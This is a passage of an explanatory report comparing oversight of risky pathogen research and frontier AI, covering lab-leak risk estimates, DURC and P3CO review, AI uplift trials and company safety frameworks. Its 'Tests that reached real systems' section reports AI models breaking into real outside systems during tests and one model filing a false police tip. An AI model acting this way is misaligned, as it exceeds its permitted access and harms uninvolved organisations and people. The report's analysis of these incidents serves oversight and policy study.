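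Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the figures as an illustration and listed reasons the true risk could be lower or higher. Most laboratories doing this work take precautions beyond level 3, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels, which made the level 3 accident rate look lower than it was.

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had made one of the disputed H5N1 viruses, accepted the method but changed nearly every input. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he pointed out that none of the infections in the US records involved a virus. That suggested a rate below one per 70,000 worker-years, or one per 7,000 years for a facility like his, where ten people had access. He then lowered the estimate further for each safety measure in place. The table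 shows how much each change lowers the estimate for one laboratory.

| Change | Lowers the estimate by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, per worker | 14 | No viral infections in the US records |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccinating staff | 3 | Flu vaccines prevent about 65% of infections |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The drugs prevent about 80% of infections |
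| Less virus shed by a vaccinated, treated worker | 100 | Assumed, citing earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 people to one or none |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumed |
| All changes together | about 40 million | |

Fouchier concluded that an infection from the facility would spread to others less than once every 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

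The two factors of 100 contribute most to the gap between the estimates, and both depend largely on someone noticing the exposure immediately. A worker who doesn't know about an exposure won't take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed (an invented figure) and that both protections fail in those cases. Their combined effect then falls from a factor of 10,000 to about 10, however well they work in the other cases. Vaccination would still help somewhat when an infection goes unnoticed.

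Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, gave evidence that exposures go unnoticed. Investigators cannot trace most laboratory infections to a cause. In three incidents that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recently disclosed, staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. Quarantine rules in the first laboratory do not cover people who handle such a sample elsewhere. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that the drugs and vaccines, even if they worked as intended, would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also objected that many of the workers in the accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so lowering the risk estimate to account for these protections counted them twice.

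The records contain no viral infections, but they cover too few laboratory-years to show that the rate is much lower than the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby started with. When an event has not happened in *n* observations, a standard upper limit on its rate is 3/*n*. Here that is 3/2,044, or about 0.15 percent per laboratory-year.

Fouchier was right that an average drawn from many laboratories may overstate the danger at a very careful one. But a total risk as low as one in 33 billion is possible only if there is virtually no way around the safeguards. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that a mislabeled sample infected someone outside the building, and a 5 percent chance that the infection then spread, the risk from that route alone would be over a thousand times Fouchier's total. The estimate also covers only one facility. Fouchier wanted the research to resume only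 in laboratories with comparable precautions, but a funding agency has to consider every laboratory that might apply.

The argument about ferrets also affects the benefit. Scientists had justified the experiments partly as a way to learn which changes in wild viruses should alarm health officials. If viruses adapted to ferrets spread poorly among people, the experiments are safer but less reliable for identifying dangerous changes. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which only a quarter of the strains made this way would be dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but officials who relied on the results would be responding to a harmless strain three times out of four.

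### A thousand pages of risk analysis

Lipsitch and Inglesby had wanted impartial analysts to do the calculation properly. During the funding pause, NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to attempt it. The firm's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) covered the subjects of the pause, influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It assessed accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits separately.

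The study mainly estimated how much risk an altered virus added to that of the natural strain, because laboratories would go on studying natural strains anyway. For accidents, the analysts modeled how equipment failures and human mistakes could combine to let a virus out. They then simulated whether the first few cases would grow into an outbreak that local health authorities could not contain, and how far a global epidemic would spread. Where they found no figures in the scientific literature, they interviewed laboratory staff.

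The firm's principal investigator, Rocco Casagrande, presented the results to the federal advisory board in January 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) found that a flu virus would have to spread as well as a pandemic strain and kill at least 5 percent of the people it infected to pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain known at the time. Every other combination of traits would pose less total global risk than the natural 1918 pandemic flu. Making bird flu or a coronavirus more transmissible could raise the risk considerably, though no animal model for studying coronavirus transmission existed then. Containment also mattered a great deal, with work on pandemic flu at level 3 about a tenth as likely to infect someone as work on seasonal flu at level 2.

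Deliberate acts turned out to pose about as much risk as accidents. Laboratories monitor their staff's health, but nobody is monitoring a member of the public who is secretly infected, so that infection is much more likely to spread. Casagrande calculated that one such infection every 50 to 200 years would match the whole risk from accidents. The analysts thought that publishing information posed little remaining risk for influenza, because the relevant methods were already in print and it was too late to keep them secret, but more for coronaviruses. They did not claim that secrecy was pointless in general.

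On benefits, the study found that some coronavirus experiments were essential for creating animals that develop a disease like the human one, which researchers need to test drugs and vaccines. For other purposes, including some work on new treatments, researchers could also use safer methods. These findings are more useful to a reviewer than a single verdict on gain-of-function research because they separate experiments that have a safer substitute from those that do not.

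The report also estimated absolute risk, though Gryphon distrusted those estimates. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, US influenza and coronavirus laboratories could expect an accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, with about a 1 in 250 chance that it would lead to a pandemic. Those figures imply one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years from all these laboratories combined. That risk is close to the upper end of what Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated for a single laboratory, but their estimate covered only the most dangerous flu work, while Gryphon's covered a wider mix.

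The main weakness was the data, which better models would not have fixed. The United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents and near misses. A year after the study, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, called for basic research on how laboratory accidents happen. Casagrande's team later began watching people work in real and simulated settings to count their mistakes. The estimates also assume US laboratory practice. DiEuliis and Giordano (2022), in *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World*, warn that this makes them less useful for judging work in countries with different standards. Anyone estimating the effect of displacement would need to judge that work.

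The study's length was another problem. It ran to 1,021 pages and even accounted for the volume of air a duck breathes in a minute. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analyst who advised the federal board's working group, told Undark that the team had been conscientious but the result was "essentially unauditable." Casagrande partly agreed, saying that people could find support in it for any case they wanted to make, and wondered whether two pages would have been more useful.

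### What the research has produced

GAO examined the question again in January 2026, this time by looking at outcomes. It reviewed 11 articles and other publications, along with biosecurity reports, and interviewed eight experts. Seven of the eight said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, although one of the seven called the advances incremental.

The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments, partly because they differed on what counts as help. One expert who saw a benefit told GAO that such research had let scientists quickly grow the COVID-19 virus in cells to test a vaccine. An expert on the other side said that developers make vaccines and drugs in response to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear there. The publications divided similarly.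 Some credited the research with adding to knowledge that vaccine developers later drew on, a standard that nearly any virology experiment meets. Others counted only research that led directly to an approved product, which very little basic research does.

No source that GAO reviewed identified an incident, illness, outbreak or pandemic that had definitively resulted from this research. Seven of the eight experts agreed, though one of them thought a laboratory accident was possible, along with other plausible explanations for the COVID-19 pandemic. The eighth said the evidence showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the research had caused the pandemic. By contrast, one expert thought that scientists could not predict the risks of this research and that people exaggerated them because they distrusted scientists and health officials.

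These findings describe the disagreement well but do little to resolve it. Seven of the 11 publications were commentaries and only two were research articles, and GAO says that its eight experts do not represent the field. The lack of a confirmed outbreak is also weaker evidence of low risk than it appears. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 laboratory-years of this work without a pandemic would be needed to lower the upper limit on the risk to 0.1 percent a year, the top of the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed in 2014.

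Benefit is even harder to estimate. People can at least try to count accidents, but a pandemic that good preparation prevented leaves no record. A discovery may take decades to prove useful, and by then many other experiments will have contributed. The estimate also depends on what the same money and scientists would otherwise have achieved. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that a risky experiment should get credit only for the benefit it adds beyond the best safer use of the same resources. According to the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and co-authors base this standard partly on the Nuremberg Code, which was written to protect people who take part in experiments. Supporters of risky experiments often reply that basic research brings benefits nobody can foresee, but the research that would replace it might also bring such benefits.

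### Testing whether a model helps

AI researchers have an advantage over virologists because they can test part of the risk without waiting for an accident. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to attempt the same tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Uplift is the difference in success between the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a large difference probably comes from the model.

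Early trials mostly asked people for written plans. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people, which found that GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance, and a RAND exercise, which found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. But a good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a viral vector used in gene therapy in place of a dangerous pathogen. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions.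 Of the 153, 77 were randomly assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other 76 could not use AI. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which means, roughly, that the data are compatible with a true ratio anywhere in that range.

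The other results leaned slightly in favor of AI:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells successfully, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant (P = 0.025) |
| Typical task, from a model combining all five | | | 1.42 times the success rate (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |
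| Steps reached along the way | Higher in 21 of 22 | | 81% to 96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task |

Hong and colleagues added the combined analysis after the trial because few people had finished the main sequence, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The cell-growing result is firmer, and the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

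### What a null result can show

Finding no significant difference does not show that there is none. At the top of the confidence interval, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent, a serious change. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

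If mid-2025 models had made beginners ten times as likely to finish, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. The trial also showed that a model's high scores on written biology tests do not translate directly into success in the lab for its users, at least for those who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

Real misuse would be harder than the trial's tasks in some ways and easier in others. The organizers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, prior training or skilled partners. A trial of volunteers also cannot measure how many people would attempt something harmful. If a model doubled that number and made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes would be 2.8 times as high, but a trial would detect only the increase in each attempt's chance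 of success.

The largest limitation is that the participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. Newer evidence suggests larger effects, but most of it comes from computer-based tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks. That figure measures accuracy on digital problems, so comparing it with Hong's 1.42 does not show that uplift tripled in a year. They also describe an analysis arguing that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than laboratory trials imply, because current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live human virus.

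Expert-level tests measure whether a model knows what a specialist knows. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about fixing laboratory problems, the best model in the original study scored 43.8 percent, while virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions within their own specialties. In another set of tests, every AI agent beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work, and a robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model. If robots take over more of the bench work, Hong's finding that beginners struggle with it will matter less.

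### How developers judge their current models

Developers cannot wait for a trial like Hong's before each release. That trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, while Anthropic released three versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026. Anthropic therefore relies on faster tests to decide whether a model has crossed one of its capability thresholds. It has two for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

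Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new models in detail, agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Earlier that year, Mythos Preview had succeeded in far more attacks on Firefox than Claude Opus 4.6, a sudden jump that tests revealed only once the new model existed. Biology is harder to check because the decisive evidence would be a working novel weapon, which nobody can responsibly try to make. Testers have to rely on substitutes, and a model could improve sharply at something the substitutes do not measure.

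The benefits of these models get much less systematic study than the dangers. Hong's participants practiced ordinary laboratory skills, so a modest gain in those skills can worry security officials and also help biology teachers. But the trial did not measure what trained biologists gain, and they are the people most likely to turn a model's help into a treatment. A fair comparison would follow the standard that Lipsitch and Inglesby set for experiments and measure how much more biologists achieve with an unrestricted model than with a restricted one and the specialized tools they already have. A developer could randomly assign working laboratories to one version or the other and know within months which group finished its analyses faster. But it might take ten years to find out whether either group's work led to a useful drug, and both models would be long obsolete by then.

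## Review by the institution or company doing the work

The first people to review a project's risks usually work for the same university or company as the scientists proposing it. In biology they sit on a committee, and in AI they are the developer's safety staff and managers. They know the work and can ask for changes before anyone has spent much money on it, but their employer benefits if the project goes ahead.

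### How a research institution reviews dual-use work

The 2014 DURC policy gave this job to an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough expertise between them to judge how others could misuse a result. Review went through six steps:

1. The investigator told the committee that a project involved one of the 15 listed agents, and whether it might have any of the seven listed effects.
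2. The committee checked both answers and decided whether the project met the definition of DURC.
3. If it did, the committee weighed the risks against the benefits.
4. The institution drafted a plan to reduce the risks.
5. The institution told the funding agency the outcome within 30 days and sent it the draft plan within 90 days, for the agency to approve.
6. The committee looked at the plan again at least once a year, and the investigator had to report changes that might alter the decision.

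The 2026 policy has replaced these rules, but it also starts with the investigator's own statement and a check by the institution. Both therefore depend on a scientist noticing and admitting that a project could be dangerous.

Many institutions also have an institutional biosafety committee, which comes from NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering. Its members check containment, training and equipment to decide whether staff can do an experiment safely in a particular building. They deal mainly with accident risk, while the review entity deals mainly with information risk. A study done in perfect containment could satisfy the committee and still produce a result that the review entity would not want a hostile reader to have. GAO explains that the policy let institutions use all or part of their biosafety committee as the review entity, so the same people may do both jobs.

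### What a mitigation plan changes

According to FDA officials who spoke to GAO, a plan can change the design of the research, add safety or security measures, or require experiments to find out whether existing drugs and vaccines still work. These measures reduce different risks. Better locks and containment make theft and accidents less likely but don't prevent misuse of published findings. Testing a drug against an altered virus doesn't make the virus less dangerous, but it shows whether doctors have a treatment. A change of design can remove the hazard altogether, for example if researchers can answer the same question with a weakened strain.

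The people who have to write mitigation plans are unsure what counts as one. In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers met for two days to discuss the new federal policy due to take effect in May 2025. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that participants could not tell whether mitigation meant stopping the research, switching to another organism or restricting who saw the results, and did not know who would judge whether a plan was good enough. One participant doubted that the label changed much in the laboratory, saying, "In the end, we do not manage it any differently." The only real difference, the participant said, was in how researchers presented their data.

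Local committees could block NIH funding. NIH officials told GAO that the agency would not fund a proposal unless the institution's own committee had approved it. How often committees withheld approval is not public.

### What is known about the effect

From December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the listed agents. The committees had to review this work, but the count does not show how much of it they found to be DURC. HHS agencies collect the outcomes, and in December 2024 they sent the president's homeland security adviser a report on the DURC projects they supported, the risks reviewers had found and the steps taken to reduce them. GAO found that the agencies had not shared this information with the public, and recommended that HHS publish what it safely could. Some officials supported releasing totals, which would show how often reviewers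 intervened without describing any experiment.

Without those totals, the best evidence comes from the people who run the reviews. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports the spring 2024 survey that Epstein compared with the federal record. The survey also covered local oversight. About half of the people contacted responded, 541 in all, and the analysis used the 520 who worked in the United States. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the DURC policy's effectiveness at reducing risk at 2.80, a little below "moderately effective." Those at universities rated its impact on research at 3.00, which is neutral. So the reviewers did not think the policy harmed research much, but they were not convinced that it made research much safer.

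These are opinions, and nobody has checked them against accidents or misuse. The survey's findings on staffing and practice are more concrete:

- **Cost.** University respondents rated the financial support for DURC oversight at 2.13 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the select agent program, which is required by law.
- **Consistency.** About 52 percent of university respondents said that their institutions reviewed some experiments beyond the policy's lists, compared with 28 percent at commercial organizations. The figure was 20 percent where one person handled biosafety and 56 percent where five or more did.
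- **Expertise.** About 70 percent of respondents spent at least three-quarters of their time on biosafety. Fewer than one in ten spent that much on biosecurity.

The same experiment might therefore get a careful review at a large university and none at a small company. Of the 407 people who answered the question, 50 did not know whether their workplace did research subject to the DURC policy. Researchers could directly test how consistent reviews are by giving several committees the same project descriptions and counting how often they agreed.

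A shortage of expertise is easier to fix than a conflict of interest. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* proposes standard screening questions, training for committee members and a national panel that local committees could consult about hard cases. It also suggests a quicker review for low-risk projects, to leave more time for the others. The quicker review would help with a complaint from participants at the 2024 workshop that the government was adding duties without money. One wondered whether staff would have to go back through about 200 existing protocols.

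### Opening the biosafety committee's files

NIH now publishes the names of biosafety committee members and requires institutions it funds for genetic engineering research to post the minutes of committee meetings held on or after June 1, 2025, as soon as the committee approves them. The minutes are meant to record the reasons for each decision, including the risk assessment, so outsiders can check whether a committee discussed a project seriously. But the rule covers only biosafety committees, so a review entity that meets separately can still keep its reasoning private.

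In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing its guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft policy for all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including work on unmodified natural pathogens. It would also cover research that NIH does not fund, if the institution receives any NIH money. The comment period ended on October 19. The table shows some of the main changes, taken from a comparison that NIH (2026) published with the draft.

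| Subject | Current guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Genetic engineering | All biohazards that may threaten human health |
| Institution's duty to NIH | Register the committee and update its details every year | Give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH must approve every four years |
| Low-risk projects | No delegated review | One member or a small group may approve certain kinds |
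| Incident reports | Public on request, under freedom-of-information law | Posted on the institution's website |
| Format of minutes and reports | Institution's choice | Standard templates |

The incident reports may be the most useful part, because reports in a common format would start to supply the accident record that Gryphon Scientific lacked. Minor incidents would not have to go to NIH, but institutions would still have to post them. The numbers will need careful reading, because a laboratory that reports every small mistake will look worse than one that hides them. The draft focuses on containing biohazards, so it would add little to what the public knows about reviews for misuse.

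### Review inside an AI company

AI developers have built a similar process around the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, but it doesn't end with review by an outside funder. Before a release, staff test the model against the thresholds and check the safeguards, managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company publishes a system card.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments does the review. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it explained that the group would read one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommend whether the model was safe enough to deploy. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group therefore cannot block a release by itself, whereas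 a university committee could keep a project from getting NIH money by withholding its approval.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on risk reports and includes rules for publishing and redacting them. In April, Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers.

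A company can also rewrite its own rules. OpenAI had said it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, under a 2025 revision, the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic once promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic (2026) described the framework as voluntary and said the new version built on more than two years of experience and would make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

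A company can reasonably revise a framework that no longer fits the technology. But a promise is most useful when keeping it is expensive, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to revise it. US state and European law now somewhat limits companies' freedom to make such revisions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet requirements in California and the European Union.

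AI companies are more open about their reviews than biology institutions are. Anyone can read a system card and dispute its conclusions, as Mowshowitz regularly does, while the results of DURC reviews go to federal officials. But the company still chooses which tests to describe, and readers cannot tell what it left out.

### Tests that reached real systems

Testing a model before release is safe only if the testers can contain it. In 2026 several companies found that they had failed to do so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued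 their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model also reached external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In response, OpenAI isolated its research systems more tightly and began work on a new version of its framework.

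In Anthropic's cases, people trusted a barrier that was not there, as laboratory staff did in 2014 when they shipped live anthrax that they thought was dead. But unlike a biology committee, which reads a proposal before the experiment, an AI company learns what a model can do by running it. The review itself can therefore cause an accident, and this risk grows as models become more capable. Four leading developers had such incidents, so carelessness at one company is a poor explanation.

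A company can also be slow to notice a problem. In July, another Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Anthropic published its findings, which allowed others to learn from them. But outsiders know mainly about the cases that companies found and chose to disclose or confirm, and calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many tests stayed contained.

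### Stanford's review of AI proposals

Stanford University has tried reviewing AI research much earlier, when scientists apply for a grant. Its usual ethics board considers harm to study participants, so it doesn't review most AI research. The Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, considers harm to everyone else. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Applicants write a page or more on what could go wrong and what they will do about it. At least two faculty panelists from different fields respond, and the panel asks some applicants for a further answer. Stanford's AI institute makes the final funding decision, but it releases the money only after the process is complete.

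In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further answers on 16, including all six large ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, panelists raised a risk the researchers had not mentioned.

Researchers on 23 of those 35 projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent, according to Stanford's CASBS research center. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a specific change they had made, and one of those had rebuilt the project around privacy. Six others expected changes later.

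Bernstein and colleagues point out that they did not know what the researchers would have done without the review, and that some had applied for the grant because of the review. They were also evaluating a process they had designed, although they brought in other researchers to conduct the interviews.

The review was less forceful about deliberate misuse. One team that wanted to analyze satellite images for environmental purposes acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use its models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to build their own. Panelists replied that merely naming the danger was ineffective, but they did not require the team to respond.

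In a letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute, described a later case. Researchers planning a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realized that someone could use it to find poisons. They offered to publish guidance on proper use and to monitor users, but the panel wanted more. After consulting federal policymakers and industry leaders, the researchers decided that existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for help, which led the panel to develop a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. By the time of the letter, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funds.

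The letter also reported that a risk of deliberate misuse came up in 61 percent of the institute's projects. A finding this common can help start a conversation but cannot be used to trigger stricter controls. The method would also be hard to apply to frontier models because, unlike a toxicity predictor, they have no stated purpose, and their developers have no grant that a panel could withhold.

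### Knowledge against independence

The three kinds of review differ most in who can refuse.

| | Institutional DURC review | AI company | Stanford's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can say no | The committee, for work that needs NIH money, and the funder | Company leadership | The AI institute, on the panel's advice |
| Who employs the reviewers | Usually the institution | The company | The university |
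| What the public sees | Little; outcomes go to federal officials | Test results and risk reports, edited by the company | Totals and a few anonymous cases |

The best argument for local review is that it can change a project while changes are still easy to make. One Stanford researcher said that the panel's concerns came too late to help because they were about data the team had already collected. A federal reviewer would usually get involved even later. A local colleague may also know that a safer strain would work, or that an investigator's last project drifted from its plan. Because local reviewers usually modify projects instead of banning them, scientists have little reason to move their work elsewhere.

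Relabeling is harder to prevent. One participant in the 2024 workshop expected investigators to become "wordsmiths" who learn to write around the policy, leaving it a "paper regulation." A local committee should be good at spotting this, but its members may not want to accuse a colleague who brings in large grants. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) accepts that self-regulation protects academic freedom and limits political interference. But it argues that self-regulation leaves too much authority with people who are not objective enough about the risks, and that vague standards make the problem worse.

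The conflict of interest is greater in an AI company. A university that refuses a project usually loses one grant, whereas a developer that holds back its best model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. The advisers also work for the executives who can overrule them. Good people may still make good decisions under those conditions, but outsiders have little reason to be confident that they will.

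Local review can be followed by further review. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the investigator first classify the work using a simple tool, and that an institutional or regional committee check the classification by a fixed deadline. An independent national board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal. An AI developer could use a similar process, in which its own staff test the model and someone with no stake in the release can block it.

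## Review by a body outside the institution or company

A local committee works for the institution that wants the project, so the United States added a second review for the pathogen research it considered most dangerous. Under Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), which took effect at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in December 2017, the department's research agencies could not fund such a proposal until HHS had agreed. Only four proposals went through the process in about seven years. AI has no equivalent, because developers pay for their own models and rarely need anyone's permission to train one. Outsiders test some models, usually by invitation, and a few governments have begun to demand more.

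### From NIH to the department

All four proposals came from NIH, which is part of HHS. They went through these steps:

1. Scientists reviewed the proposal for NIH and judged its merit.
2. NIH staff decided whether the work was reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP).
3. If it was, NIH referred the proposal to HHS with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
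4. A review group at HHS assessed it against eight criteria.
5. HHS told NIH whether the work was acceptable, and with what changes.
6. NIH made the funding decision. It could not fund work that HHS had rejected, but it could turn down work that HHS had approved.

Epstein explains that review above the funding agency was meant to provide "some measure of independence." That independence was limited because a department judged proposals that its own agency wanted to fund, and saw only those the agency chose to send. No other department set up its own review process, so the 2014 funding pause stayed in force for all the others.

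### The eight criteria

In plain words, the White House's 2017 guidance required that:

1. Independent experts have found the science sound.
2. The pathogen that the work would create is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The possible benefits to society justify the possible risks.
4. No safer method could answer the same question equally well.
5. The scientists and their institution can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to an accident or a security breach.
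6. They will communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding lets the government oversee the project and manage its risks throughout.
8. The work is ethically justifiable.

Earlier versions of the sixth criterion called for scientists to share their results broadly, but the 2017 version acknowledged that doing so could sometimes make misuse more likely.

The White House wanted projects to satisfy all eight criteria. HHS told its reviewers to "consider" them along with other relevant factors, and Epstein points out that this wording let reviewers trade one criterion against another. It is not known whether they ever did.

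### Pathogens that would not otherwise exist

The second criterion has the longest history. When HHS began its extra review of H5N1 bird flu proposals in 2013, it would approve a proposal only if the virus to be created could evolve naturally. The federal advisory board kept that test in 2016 and asked for scientific evidence that a pathogen met it. The White House widened the test in 2017 to include any pathogen that was a "credible source" of a pandemic, because a future pandemic might come from a pathogen that did not evolve naturally. The 2024 policy left the test out.

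Epstein considers that a serious mistake and calls the missing test the "No Blue Sky" principle, under which nobody should build a pandemic pathogen that is purely imagined. Scientists justify this research as preparation for an outbreak. If the pathogen would almost certainly never arise naturally, there is no outbreak to prepare for, and it is likely to infect people only if it escapes from the project or is stolen.

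A little algebra shows why the test matters. Suppose that a pandemic of the new pathogen would do harm *H*. Let *p* be the chance that the pathogen appears without the research, *f* the share of the harm that knowledge from the research would then prevent, and *q* the chance that the project itself starts the pandemic. The research prevents an expected harm of *pfH* and adds an expected harm of *qH*, so it is worth doing only if

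*pf* > *q*.

*H* cancels out. A deadlier pathogen makes preparation more valuable and an escape more harmful by the same factor, so deadliness is not a reason to make it. If *q* is 1 in 10,000 and *f* is 10 percent (both invented figures), *p* must be above 1 in 1,000 for the project to pass. For a pathogen that there is no reason to expect, *p* is close to zero and the project fails.

The sum leaves out any general knowledge the experiment produces, which is where Epstein sees the danger. The 2024 policy still required benefits to justify risks, but rules of this kind do not require the benefits to be specific or likely, so a reviewer could decide that a vague gain in understanding justified almost any risk. A careful reviewer would reject a project with a tiny *p* under the third criterion anyway, but a separate question about where else the pathogen might come from is harder to avoid.

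The test would not have settled every case. Supporters of the 2011 H5N1 experiments valued them for identifying mutations that might let the virus become airborne in nature. Before the experiments, there was much weaker evidence that such a virus was a credible threat. Reviewers can therefore face a proposal whose main purpose is to produce the evidence they need to apply the test.

The U.S. government's 2026 policy does not restore the principle by name, but it lets the new review body write its own criteria, which could include the principle.

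### Four cases

ASPR's *Research Reviews*, from the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness, gives the official account of what went through P3CO.

| Referred | Project | HHS finding | What NIH did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu viruses could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019; support has since ended |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the funds in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
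| 2019 | A program of influenza research centers | ePPP part not acceptable as proposed | Funded only the rest, until March 2021 |
| 2024 | Not public | ePPP part not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

The two projects approved with changes were older than P3CO. Both had passed scientific review in 2013, but the October 2014 pause stopped part of the work, so NIH moved the money to other research within the same grants. The experiments stayed paused for more than four years, and one of the two projects then had at most 20 months of funding left.

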